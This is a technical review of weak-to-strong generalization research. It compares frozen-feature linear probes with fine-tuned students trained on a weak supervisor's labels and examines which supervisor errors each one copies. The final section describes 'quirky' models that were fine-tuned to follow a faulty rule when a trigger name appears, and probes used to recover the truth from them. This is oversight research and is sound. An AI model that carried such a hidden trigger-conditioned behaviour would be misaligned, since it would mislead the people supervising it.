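When a student trains on easy questions and then answers hard ones, feature distortion from fine-tuning could favour a probe. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of shift in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, mostly with correct labels. Their results therefore provide little evidence about copying a supervisor's errors, but they compare a frozen model with a partly trainable one under a realistic shift.

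Their main model was Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. They trained it on 160 questions at a time, with five random selections of training data. For multiple-choice questions, their probe joins the question to each possible answer, takes the activations at the last token, and gives each answer a linear score. It then picks the answer with the highest score. To fine-tune the model, they used rank-16 QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a compressed copy of the model.

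They scored each method by the share of the possible improvement that easy questions deliver:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained).

Here, "easy" and "hard" are the accuracies on hard test questions after training on easy and hard questions respectively, and "untrained" is the model's accuracy without any training. The share was usually between 70% and 100%, and Hase and colleagues report that this holds for probes, QLoRA and examples placed in the prompt. With QLoRA, it stayed in that range on school science questions, high-school and college science and mathematics, and trivia questions that need several steps of reasoning, but it looked lower on multi-step arithmetic problems.

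Training the features on easy questions therefore didn't obviously hurt performance on hard ones in most of these tests. But 160 examples and low-rank updates leave little room to distort the features, and full fine-tuning on tens of thousands of examples could still do so. Methods with similar ratios can also differ in accuracy, because a method that does badly after training on hard questions has less to recover.

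In one experiment, Hase and colleagues also trained a probe on science and mathematics questions after adding errors to the labels, at twice the rate for college questions as for high-school ones. When at least 10% of the high-school labels and 20% of the college labels were wrong, the probe did better on college questions after training on the high-school set than after training on the college set. A weak supervisor that labels only what it can judge might therefore be more useful than one that labels everything. However, the experiment used simulated errors rather than an actual supervisor's.

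### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | Student's labels | Probe | Compared with | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, language tasks | Correct | 72% | Full fine-tuning: 82% | Last layer only |
| The same tasks | Weak | Below 72% | Full fine-tuning: below 78% | Upper limits only; supervisor not specified |
| All-probe version | Weak, from a probe | Beats its supervisor | Full fine-tuning: higher accuracy, similar trends | Supervisor changes with the student |
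| AlexNet and DINO ResNet-50 | Weak | 60.7% | Supervisor: 56.6% | No fine-tuned student |
| AlexNet and DINO ViT-B/8 | Weak | 64.2% | Supervisor: 56.6% | No fine-tuned student; shorter training |
| Li and colleagues, CLIP | Weak | Often close to the supervisor | Trained prototypes: 3.67% above strong baselines | Prototypes also use frozen image features |
| EleutherAI, 21 language datasets | Weak | Poor on many datasets, better on a few | Rank-8 LoRA: better overall | Middle layer; LoRA instead of full fine-tuning |
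| Hase and colleagues, easy to hard | Correct | Usually 70–100% of the gap recovered | QLoRA: similar on most tasks | Only 160 examples; no weak supervisor |

### Which ceiling to use

A probe's PGR can fall by more than half when the ceiling is a fully fine-tuned model rather than a probe trained on correct labels. In an invented example, the supervisor has 65% accuracy and a student probe trained on its labels reaches 69%. If the ceiling is a probe trained on correct labels, with 72% accuracy, the student has recovered 4 of 7 points, or 57%. If the ceiling is a fully fine-tuned model with 82% accuracy, the same student has recovered 4 of 17 points, or 24%.

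Suppose a fine-tuned student reaches 73% on the same weak labels. It recovers 8 of the 17 points between the weak supervisor's accuracy and its own ceiling, or 47%. The probe recovers a larger share, 57%, because its ceiling is lower, even though it is four points less accurate than the fine-tuned student.

Measuring a method against its own ceiling shows how much of what it could have learned was lost to wrong labels, which is useful for studying how errors spread. A common ceiling is useful for finding the better student, because scores against it always rank methods with the same supervisor by accuracy.

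In the AlexNet results, PGR and accuracy rank two frozen students in opposite orders. The ResNet-50 probe has the higher PGR, 57.8% against 41.5%, but the ViT-B/8 probe is 3.5 points more accurate. When calculated with the ViT-B/8 ceiling of 74.9%, the ResNet-50 probe's PGR is only 22%.

A probe's lower ceiling can also bring the denominator of its PGR close to zero. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports accuracies of 83.8%, 78.9% and 79.1% on three tasks for the supervisor, a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights, and ceilings of 93.4%, 89.9% and 89.7% for a Qwen model with 14 billion. If a probe's ceiling on those tasks were ten points lower, as it was on average in the 2023 language comparison, it would be 0.4 points below the supervisor's accuracy on the first task and at most one point above it on the other two. One more correct answer per hundred questions would then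 change the probe's PGR by about 100 percentage points or more.

Hase and colleagues measure improvement from the untrained strong model, rather than from the trained weak model, because the untrained strong model can be much better. Burns and colleagues found such cases on chess puzzles, where some large students did worse after training on a much weaker supervisor's moves than with no training. In the invented example, if the strong model already scored 70% when simply asked the questions, the probe would be less accurate than the untrained model but would still have a PGR of 57% against its own ceiling.

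A fair comparison therefore needs six accuracies: the supervisor's, the untrained student's, and those of the probe and the fine-tuned student when each is trained on weak labels and on correct labels. Readers can calculate any version of PGR from these.

### Layer, tuning effort and compute

EleutherAI found that probes on middle layers did a little better than those on early or late ones. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) fits probes with correct labels at every layer and at many points during pretraining. It mainly reports the last layer, on the grounds that this layer gathers the context needed for a prediction. The best layer probably depends on the model and the task. The last layer has to support next-word prediction, and information useful for classification may be easier to read in earlier layers, before the network has turned it into a prediction.

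Probing a different layer might raise the probe's ceiling accuracy and so shrink the ten-point deficit in the 2023 comparison, but EleutherAI's results give only modest hope of that. The team varied the layer, the penalty and the number of neighbours, and no combination looked clearly better than its original settings. The logistic probes did best with a penalty near 0.01, "when it works at all".

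Using held-out weak labels to choose which layer to probe works as poorly as using them to choose the regularisation penalty, because it tends to select a layer that clearly represents the supervisor's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues found that when they used correct labels to choose when to stop fine-tuning, the student's PGR on language tasks was about 15 percentage points higher than when they trained to the end, and about 10 points higher than when they used weak labels to choose. An experimenter who tuned one method with correct labels and the other with weak labels could therefore create a difference between them that has nothing to do with whether the model's weights were frozen. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, leaving out the largest model and most of the datasets.

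Trying another setting also takes far less compute with a probe than with full fine-tuning, as a rough calculation for an 8-billion-weight model shows. A forward pass, which processes an example once, takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A training step takes about three times as much because it also computes how the loss depends on every weight, so two epochs of full fine-tuning take about as much compute as six forward passes over the data. A probe needs one forward pass to store the activations. Fitting a two-output head on them for 200 epochs then adds about 10 million operations per example, compared with 1.6 trillion for the forward pass on a 100-token question.

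Trying ten penalties on the stored activations takes almost no extra compute, while trying ten learning rates for full fine-tuning takes the equivalent of 60 forward passes. Trying every layer also requires few resources. At two bytes per number, the last-token activations from all 32 layers of Llama 3 take about 260 kilobytes per example, or roughly 5 gigabytes for 20,000 examples. Full fine-tuning with Adam needs much more memory during training because it stores a gradient and two running averages for each weight, as well as the weight itself. LoRA saves most of that memory but still requires a forward and backward pass through the network at every step.

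With equal compute, one could therefore try far more settings for the probe than for the fine-tuned student. Trying the same number of settings for both would leave most of the probe's compute unused. Forward passes account for most of the probe's compute, so anyone who has already fine-tuned a student on weak labels can add a probe on the same labels with about a sixth of the compute of a two-epoch fine-tuning run.

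## How fine-tuning on weak labels can improve the features

Fine-tuning on a weak supervisor's labels can make the correct answers easier to read from the student's features, even though some of the labels are wrong. The main evidence comes from Burns and colleagues, who fine-tuned a student on weak labels, discarded its head and fitted a linear probe to the new features with correct labels. The probe averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for a correct-label probe on the original features and 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels therefore closed 60% of the gap between the original-feature probe and full fine-tuning.

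### What the new probe measures

A linear probe on the fine-tuned features can reproduce the head it replaces, because that head is also a weighted sum of those features. With enough correct labels, the new probe should therefore do about as well as the fine-tuned student or better. Part of the rise from 72% to 78% may occur only because a linear probe can now read the student's own answers from the features. But the new probe also did noticeably better than the student, so the features contained information about the correct answers that the weak-label head had used badly.

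An invented example shows when such information exists. Suppose the truth is p, which the pretrained features cannot express linearly, and the weak labels are p + 0.4c, where p and c are orthogonal and each has a mean square of 1. A student that fits these labels has a mean squared error of 0.16. If fine-tuning has produced separate features for p and c, a new probe trained on correct labels gives c zero weight and removes the error. If fine-tuning has produced only the combination p + 0.4c, the new probe can only rescale it, which lowers the error to 0.14. The result of Burns and colleagues suggests that real students keep the truth and the weak labels' errors at least partly separate.

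The last step used correct labels, so the 78% is a diagnostic, not the score of a weak-to-strong method. Fine-tuning must also have made the weak labels, including their errors, easier to predict from the features, since the trained head fits them, but the experiment doesn't measure how much easier. Some of the information may already have been linear in an earlier layer, in which case fine-tuning only carried it forward to the last one.

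Some of the improvement may come from the inputs rather than the labels. In a separate experiment on reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and answers, without using the human preferences between answers. Weak-to-strong training then recovered about 10 to 20 percentage points more of the performance gap, even though the extra training also raised the ceiling. When they also used correct labels to choose when to stop training, PGR reached roughly 30–40%. Humans or stronger models had written some of the answers, so the student may have gained some ability from that text. For the 78% result, a useful control would be to train a student on the task's text alone and then probe it with correct labels.

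### Networks trained on a misleading cue

Burns and colleagues link their result to research on spurious correlations, cues that predict the label in the training data but are irrelevant to the task. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that networks that rely on such a cue often learn the relevant features too.

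Their main example is Waterbirds, a dataset in which a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, and the other 240 show waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on all the images, froze it and fitted a new last layer on held-out images. These images had correct labels and included equal numbers from each combination of bird and background. They call this method deep feature reweighting. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination the classifier handles worst.

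They repeated the procedure on three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences relate, and words such as "never" are the cue for contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The table also gives results for networks fine-tuned on data without exceptions to the cue. The researchers fitted the new last layer of these networks on balanced training data.

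| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Fine-tuned on all data | With a new last layer | Fine-tuned without exceptions | With a new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 31.9 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 21.7 | 89.0 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 66.0 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 8.4 | 66.5 |

Replacing the last layer of the networks fine-tuned on all the data lowered their average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points. This is expected, because the average is weighted by the training proportions, and the cue usually predicts the correct label in the training data.

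Fine-tuning contributed to these results. When Kirichenko and colleagues used balanced data to fit the last layer on ImageNet features that they had not fine-tuned, worst-group accuracy was 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA. When they fine-tuned the features on the biased data before fitting the last layer, those scores were 4.2 and 15.2 points higher. These gains are the closest parallel to the rise from 72% to 78% on language tasks.

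The labels in these datasets are correct, however, so the parallel with a weak supervisor is incomplete. A supervisor that labeled every Waterbirds image by its background would be right on the 4,555 matching images and wrong on the other 240. Fine-tuning without those 240 images is equivalent to using this supervisor's labels with all the mistakes removed. If the mistakes stayed in, training on those images would also push the student away from the bird's own features, an effect the experiments above don't include.

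Useful features don't always survive training, even when the labels are correct. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from random weights on images that joined an easy part, a handwritten 0 or 1, to a harder part that defined the class. When the harder part was a car or a truck and the digit predicted the class perfectly, a new last layer recovered the class with accuracy only comparable to the 61.4% they got from a network that had learned only to tell the digits apart. When the correlation was 99%, the new last layer nearly matched a network trained without the digits.

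*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) extends deep feature reweighting to features from every layer. The selected features come mostly from the deeper layers.

### Learning a feature the supervisor cannot represent

*From Linear to Nonlinear*, by Oh, Song and Yun, explains one way the features can come to suit the task better. Theories with fixed features, such as that of Xue and colleagues, cannot explain this change.

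In this model, each input has three patches, two with signals of the class and one with random noise. An easy signal is a fixed vector for each class. A hard signal is also specific to its class, but it can appear as ν or −ν. The supervisor is linear, so it gives ν and −ν opposite scores and misclassifies half of the inputs that contain only hard signals. The student is a two-layer network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so it can use some units for ν and others for −ν.

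The student learns the hard signals from inputs that contain one easy and one hard signal, because the supervisor can label these inputs correctly using the easy one. In the simulation, 40% of inputs have only easy signals, 30% have only hard ones and 30% have both. The supervisor's accuracy is 85.1%, about what we would expect if it guessed on the 30% with only hard signals. Among all inputs with a hard signal, 75% still have correct labels, since the supervisor is right on all the mixed ones and half of the others.

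What happens next depends on the number of weak labels. If labels are scarce, the student ends up fitting all of them, including the wrong ones. Its error on new inputs is nevertheless close to zero when the number of labels is well above

σ⁴d / (p²‖ν‖⁴),

where σ is the strength of the noise, d is the length of a patch, p is the share of mixed inputs and ‖ν‖ is the length of the hard signal. With too few labels, the error is at least 0.12 times the share of inputs that have only hard signals. Leaving aside constants that the theorem does not specify, the expression comes to about 150 in the simulation. A student with 75 labels stayed near its supervisor's accuracy, while a student with 2,000 exceeded it.

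If labels are abundant, a student whose training is stopped early gives the true answer even on training inputs that the supervisor mislabelled. In a simulation with 20,000 labels, the student's accuracy rose until it was almost perfect, then fell as training continued. Oh, Song and Yun prove the early improvement but not the later decline.

They also tested a version of this with pairs of handwritten digits, dimming some digits to 2% of their brightness to make them hard. The student was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The standard deviations of the student's accuracy over five runs ranged from 1.2 to 4.0 points, so the rise and fall could be partly due to chance.

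The student in this theory starts from random weights, and its second layer stays fixed, so the theory shows that weak labels can create a useful feature, but not that they bring out one already learned in pretraining. The theory also requires enough mixed inputs to outweigh the supervisor's mistakes. If the simulated supervisor got every hard-only input wrong instead of half of them, only 50% of the inputs with a hard signal would have correct labels, and the signal would no longer be associated with its class in the labels on these inputs.

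### Finding a direction that pretraining has narrowed down

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start from a pretrained student. They model a reward, a number that scores a response, as a sum of functions, one for each task. Each function depends only on the input's projection onto one direction. The student has learned from pretraining which low-dimensional subspace contains each task's direction, but not the direction itself. The student is a two-layer network with a separate group of units for each task, and the supervisor is a small network that specialises in one task, the target task.

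Training then goes as follows:

1. The student generates an input, almost always from the target task's subspace.
2. The supervisor gives it a score r, which the algorithm clips to a small range.
3. The algorithm uses r·eʳ as the label and takes one gradient step on the student's first layer.

The change of label in step 3 speeds up learning. Let z be the cosine of the angle between a unit and the target direction. With the original scores, the gradient's component towards that direction is proportional to z^(p−1), where p is at least 3 and depends on the shape of the reward function. With the changed labels, it is proportional to z. If p is 4 and a unit starts at z = 0.09, a typical value for a random direction in a 128-dimensional subspace, z³ is about 0.0007.

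Awano and Suzuki prove that a constant fraction of the target units align with the target direction after on the order of s^(3/2) examples, up to logarithmic factors, where s is the dimension of the target subspace. The number of examples needed barely depends on the full input dimension. The units for other tasks stay close to their pretrained directions, provided those directions overlap little with the target subspace and the other tasks have enough units. As in the theory of feature distortion, gradient updates point along the training inputs, so inputs confined to one subspace have little effect on units outside it.

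In the simulation, inputs have 1,024 dimensions and the directions of the two tasks have a cosine of 0.3. After 10,000 steps, the target units that started with a good enough alignment had reached an alignment of about 0.95, and the units for the other task stayed near 1.0 with their own direction. The comparison was ordinary fine-tuning, in which the labels come directly from the true target function and the inputs vary in every direction. After 20 million steps, the target units had still not converged, and the units for the other task had drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction.

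That comparison changes the inputs and the form of the labels as well as their source, so it doesn't show that weak labels preserve features better than correct ones. The theorem also requires a very good supervisor, with error at most of order 1/√s, and the guarantee for the student's alignment is never tighter than the supervisor's error. Awano and Suzuki say the student surpasses its supervisor in the sense that it learns the target task and keeps abilities the supervisor lacks. They do not prove that it corrects the supervisor's mistakes on the target task.

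### The starting point that pretraining supplies

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies how close to the truth the student must start. The correct answer for an input x is f(v\*·x), where f is nonlinear and v\* is a fixed direction. The inputs vary most along another direction, and the paper models pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds that direction. If it is close to v\*, the student starts near the truth. A student that starts from a random direction fails even with correct labels when the number of examples is only proportional to the input dimension.

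Let D be the distance between the student's direction w and v\*. Inside a cone around v\*, the gradient ∇L of the loss on weak labels satisfies

∇L · (w − v\*) ≥ μD² − φD,

where μ reflects the curvature of the loss with correct labels and φ is the largest error that the weak labels cause in the gradient. The right-hand side is positive whenever D is greater than φ/μ, so gradient descent pulls the student towards the truth until it is roughly that close. For three activation functions, the paper guarantees a cone of between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees. In simulations, starting points up to about 50 degrees away also worked.

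The bound can guarantee that the student improves on its supervisor only if the supervisor's direction lies outside the cone. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows this. The student has the same form as the supervisor, so it fits the weak labels perfectly when w equals the supervisor's direction, and the gradient there is zero. If that direction lies inside the cone, the inequality implies that the supervisor is within φ/μ of the truth. The paper's limit on the student's squared distance is never below 2φ²/μ², at least twice the supervisor's squared distance. In the simulations, well-pretrained students did overtake their supervisors, but with long training they slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's error.

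The paper also tests real language models, using 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. Each checkpoint was trained to judge how harmless or helpful an answer is, using labels from models with about a billion weights. Weak-to-strong training failed for roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints. Performance then improved and levelled off. On the harmlessness data, the accuracy of a probe trained on correct labels explained about 90% of the variation in weak-to-strong performance across the Pythia checkpoints. These results show that better pretrained features make a better student. They don't test whether weak labels improve the features further, because the reported student accuracies come from a linear head on a frozen network.

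### Fitting the final probe without correct labels

Burns and colleagues suggest turning their diagnostic into a two-step method. Fine-tuning on weak labels would first make the truth more linearly represented in the model's features, and a simpler weak-to-strong method based on probes would then extract it. They do not test the second step.

Training an ordinary probe on the same weak labels would achieve little. The loss is convex in the head, so if fine-tuning has converged, its head already fits the weak labels as well as any head on the fine-tuned features can, and a new probe would make the same predictions. In the example with separate features for p and c, it would again give c a weight of 0.4 and reproduce the error of 0.16. A new probe can differ if fine-tuning stopped early, or if the probe has its own penalty or a different loss, such as the confidence loss. Any gain would then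 depend on that penalty or loss favouring the truth over the supervisor's errors.

A small set of correct labels would help more, but the choice of examples matters. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes deep feature reweighting as requiring a small balanced dataset that the misleading cue does not affect. For a weak supervisor, this dataset must include examples the supervisor gets wrong, because on the examples it gets right, the correct hard labels match its own and add no information about its mistakes. If the supervisor is 80% accurate, 500 randomly chosen examples will include about 100 of its errors. If people can supply correct labels only for easy questions, which the supervisor also gets right, the set may include almost none.

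A small balanced set can still contain thousands of examples. On MultiNLI, the smallest of the six groups in the validation data has 613 examples, so a set with equal numbers from each group has 3,678. To avoid memorization, Kirichenko and colleagues used a penalty that sets many of the probe's weights to zero, and averaged ten probes trained on different balanced subsets. Training the probe on examples that the network had not seen during fine-tuning also helped. When they used balanced training data instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 90.2% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA. A few correct labels may be enough to train a probe but not a whole network. When the researchers trained every layer from scratch on the balanced validation data, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6% on Waterbirds.

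Kirichenko and colleagues also describe a follow-up by Qiu and colleagues (2023) that doesn't need the balanced set. It holds back some of the training data and gives more weight to the examples on which the fine-tuned network has a high loss. These tend to be the exceptions to the misleading cue when the labels are correct. With weak labels, a high loss may mean that the student is right and the supervisor is wrong, in which case the method would give more weight to the supervisor's errors.

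*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* presents a method for improving the labels before training. The method smooths the weak labels over a graph of the examples and uses the smoothed labels only where a separate classifier predicts that the student would answer incorrectly. This reduces the number of bad labels, but the method then fine-tunes the student on the resulting labels and does not fit a probe at the end.

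Awano and Suzuki's theory also leaves out the final layer, because they analyse only the first layer of their student. They point out that fitting the second layer to the supervisor's scores would drive the weights for all other tasks towards zero, since those scores contain no information about the other tasks. The student would still have the features for those tasks but would stop using them. They suggest penalising changes from the second layer's starting weights as a possible remedy.

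Anyone with correct labels for a final probe could also add them to the fine-tuning data or use them to choose when to stop fine-tuning. A fair test of fine-tuning followed by probing would have to give these alternatives the same correct labels.

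## Which kinds of error each student copies

A linear probe can copy a supervisor's systematic error only if the model's frozen features already encode the error's pattern, whereas fine-tuning can create a feature for it. Researchers have directly measured this copying in fine-tuned students, but they have done so for probes in only one artificial experiment.

### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

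In the invented example below, a supervisor answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 300 wrong. Three students trained on its labels each get 240 wrong, so all three have the same PGR.

| Supervisor's errors repeated | Supervisor's errors corrected | New mistakes | Agreement with supervisor | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 140 | 66% | 33% |
| 150 | 150 | 90 | 76% | 50% |
| 210 | 90 | 30 | 88% | 70% |

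With only two possible answers, three simpler numbers determine error agreement:

error agreement = ½ + (agreement − student's accuracy) / (2 × supervisor's error rate).

In the last row, this gives 0.5 + 0.12/0.6 = 0.7. Error agreement is above 50% exactly when the student matches the supervisor more often than it matches the correct answers. The student's overall agreement with the supervisor is above the supervisor's accuracy exactly when the student repeats more of the supervisor's errors than it adds new ones.

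Errors that the student copies from the weak model are harder to catch than new ones, because comparing the two models' answers shows a disagreement where the student makes a new mistake but not where it repeats an old one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's output or a human annotator, as long as it makes different errors.

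### What fine-tuned students repeat

Burns and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuned students often agreed with their supervisors, in many cases noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. This held for language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling, and for all model sizes. By the reasoning above, students whose agreement exceeded their supervisor's accuracy copied more errors than they introduced.

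Larger students repeated a smaller share of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did. This surprised the researchers, because the larger models had more capacity to fit the labels and the same instruction to imitate them. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that overall agreement also fell in later experiments, from 0.90 to 0.87, as the student grew. That figure includes agreement on both the supervisor's right and wrong answers, so it is weak evidence about error agreement.

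A student can repeat its supervisor's errors without copying them, because a question may be hard for both models, and on a yes-or-no question two wrong answers always match. A baseline for this is the share of the supervisor's errors that the strong model also makes after training on correct labels. If that share is 25% and the weakly trained student repeats 60%, the wrong labels account for about 35 percentage points. The published curves don't include this baseline, so part of the decline with size may be because larger models answer more questions correctly.

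The two models' knowledge before training matters too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses complementary knowledge, meaning that the two models are right about different questions, to explain how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% after training on labels from a supervisor with 70%. The study measures how similar the supervisor and the untrained student are, and tests whether this predicts the improvement. Li and Cai cite the paper as evidence that the gain depends on more than the supervisor's accuracy.

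The confidence loss reduced copying in fine-tuned students. It replaces the weak label q with the target

(1 − α)q + αh,

where h is the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. Burns and colleagues raised α to 0.75 for their largest students over the first fifth of training. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 but the student leans towards "yes", the target is 0.025 + 0.75 = 0.775. Training then pushes the student further towards "yes" despite the supervisor's confident "no".

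The loss lowered the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, overall agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which means the student agreed with fewer than half of the supervisor's wrong answers.

### Learning the supervisor's rule within one epoch

In reward modelling, the student's accuracy usually rose throughout training when student and supervisor were close in size. When the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. By then the student had seen each example at most once, so the fall can't be due to repeated exposure to individual labels. The student must have been learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors that carried over to new questions.

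Stopping training when accuracy on correct labels peaked raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and about 15 on language tasks. Stopping based on held-out weak labels raised it by only about 5 points on language tasks. Burns and colleagues caution that the peak accuracies may be slightly too high, because the highest point on a noisy curve is often high partly by chance.

On language tasks with a large gap between the weak and strong models, using correct labels rather than weak labels to choose when to stop training improved results by about 15 points with ordinary training and 5 with the confidence loss. The smaller improvement fits the finding that the confidence loss reduces copying of the weak model's errors.

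Moniri and Hassani describe a related danger in a two-layer network. Their student has learned a hard, general skill in pretraining, and the supervisor teaches it an easier, task-specific one. Updating the student's first layer for too long on the supervisor's labels can make it forget the hard skill. A probe can't lose the feature behind that skill this way, though its new head may give the feature little weight if the weak labels contain no information about it.

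### Simulated supervisors

Burns and colleagues also made artificial labels to test how the pattern of errors affects the student. In one experiment, which used only linear probes, they took the activations of a mid-sized model on SciQ, a set of science questions, and trained supervisors on the first k activations with 10,000 correct labels. Each supervisor then gave hard labels to another 13,000 examples, and the student was a probe on all the activations. The student could therefore express any rule its supervisor learned.

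For comparison, the researchers flipped correct labels at random to match each supervisor's accuracy. They also added random flips to the labels of the supervisor with 300 activations.

A second experiment used several sets of labels for each language dataset, all as accurate as a real weak model's labels. The sets differed in which questions were mislabeled: random ones, the longest, the shortest, those on which the strong ceiling model was least confident, or those it answered correctly with the most confidence.

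| Source of the wrong labels | Student | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on some of the activations | Probe on all activations | Little improvement; agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy |
| Random flips at the same rate | Probe on all activations | Accuracy well above that of the labels |
| Probe on 300 activations, plus random flips | Probe on all activations | Accuracy close to that of the 300-activation probe |
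| Real weak model | Language model | Often improves first, then learns the errors |
| Flips on the longest questions | Language model | Learns the errors much faster |
| Random flips | Language model | Often improves throughout training |

The all-probe results match the projection formula. When the student's features can express the whole error, freezing them does almost nothing to stop the student from copying it. The probe removed the random flips but kept the underlying rule, because nothing in the labels distinguishes that rule from the truth. Agreement still stayed below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to limited data and a light penalty on the weights.

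Across the language datasets, equally accurate labels produced very different students. Burns and colleagues add that errors a student will ignore, such as random noise, are easy to invent, but that we can learn little about human supervisors from them because human errors have structure.

### Errors made by people

*Label Noise* (2024) compares a linear probe with LP-FT, which trains the probe first and then all the weights, on image labels that contain real human mistakes. When trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 95.9% with LP-FT and 90.2% with the probe. When trained on the noisiest set of human labels, LP-FT fell about 24 points to 71.9%, while the probe fell only 4.9 points to 85.3%.

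The probe didn't always outperform LP-FT. It led by less than one point on three moderately noisy label sets, and LP-FT led by 2.9 points on the cleanest human labels. On CIFAR-100, which has more categories, LP-FT lost about twice as many points as the probe when the labels were noisy, but it remained slightly ahead, at 63.9% against 62.9%.

This is good evidence that freezing can limit the damage from human error. It is weaker evidence about copying, because accuracy on new images doesn't show whether the network repeated the annotators' mistakes or made different ones. Annotators' errors also differ from those of a single supervisor that applies one faulty rule.

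### Errors that a probe can ignore

A calculation that does not appear in these papers shows why some systematic errors may affect the two students differently. Let the correct answer f be +1 or −1 equally often. If the supervisor flips a random 30% of answers, the average label on a question is 0.7f − 0.3f = 0.4f. This average is smaller in size than f but has the same sign on every question, so a student with enough data recovers f.

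Now suppose the supervisor is right on easy questions and wrong on hard ones. Let h be +1 for easy questions and −1 for hard ones, and let 30% of questions be hard, regardless of the correct answer. The weak label is the product fh. A probe whose features encode f and h separately can't form this product. Its best fit is again 0.4f, because the average of fh × f is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and h alone doesn't help predict the label. The probe answers every question correctly, including those the supervisor gets wrong.

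A fully fine-tuned student can create a feature for the product and learn the supervisor's rule, which raises its error agreement from 0% to 100%. The same argument applies to flips on the longest questions, with h marking length instead of difficulty. Language-model students learned these errors especially fast in the simulated experiment, so freezing may help a great deal with them.

In practice, a wide network may already encode the product, and a probe can then copy the errors too. The feature for the correct answer may also be weak or absent on hard questions. If the supervisor guesses on those questions, its labels there average out to zero, and the student has to generalize from the easy ones.

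Removing the hard questions is not a reliable fix. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct labels. The models improved on average, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did no better than the untrained model, and sometimes slightly worse. In other tests, the researchers kept only the weak labels the supervisor was most confident about, 5% to 20% of each class. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%.

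Other systematic errors come from misleading cues. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses a student that fits a linear predictor to features, some of which encode the group an example belongs to, such as the background in a picture of a bird. A quantity in its error formula measures how many dimensions of group information the student learns from the supervisor, and it is smallest when the two models' group features are orthogonal. As with the car example earlier, a student is less likely to copy its supervisor's errors if it encodes the cue differently.

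### When the features encode the supervisor's answer

Freezing the student's features does the least to prevent copied errors when those features encode what the supervisor would answer. Suppose the features include both the correct answer f and the supervisor's answer s. The weak labels are exactly s, so a probe trained to convergence gives s a weight of 1 and f a weight of 0. The probe then repeats every error the supervisor makes, even if the supervisor is right 99% of the time.

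Early stopping can help only if the truth is much more prominent in the features. If the two answers occupy separate, orthogonal directions with variances ψ_f and ψ_s, and the supervisor's accuracy is p, the average product of f and s is 2p − 1. Early in training, the probe's score is therefore proportional to

ψ_f(2p − 1)f + ψ_s s.

Where the two answers differ, the probe gives the true one only if ψ_f(2p − 1) is larger than ψ_s, where p is the supervisor's accuracy. The variance ψ_f must therefore be more than 1.25 times ψ_s when the supervisor is 90% accurate, and more than 2.5 times ψ_s when it is 70% accurate.

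Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case with fine-tuned students by adding a sentence to every question stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. The student could then imitate the supervisor by reading the prompt. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 ± 0.003. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046 ± 0.108. They didn't report the same test with probes, but a probe could also imitate the supervisor this way if the activations encoded the added sentence.

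Mallen and colleagues show that one set of activations can support both a truthful probe and a misleading one. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when "Bob" appears. In one of their 12 datasets, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. In another, he judges whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for negation words. Fine-tuning eight base models on each dataset produced 96 "quirky" models.

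The researchers then trained linear probes on prompts with Alice, using her correct labels, and tested them on prompts with Bob. The best method, logistic regression on the activations for a statement paired with each of the two possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between untruthful and truthful contexts. It recovered 75% when trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

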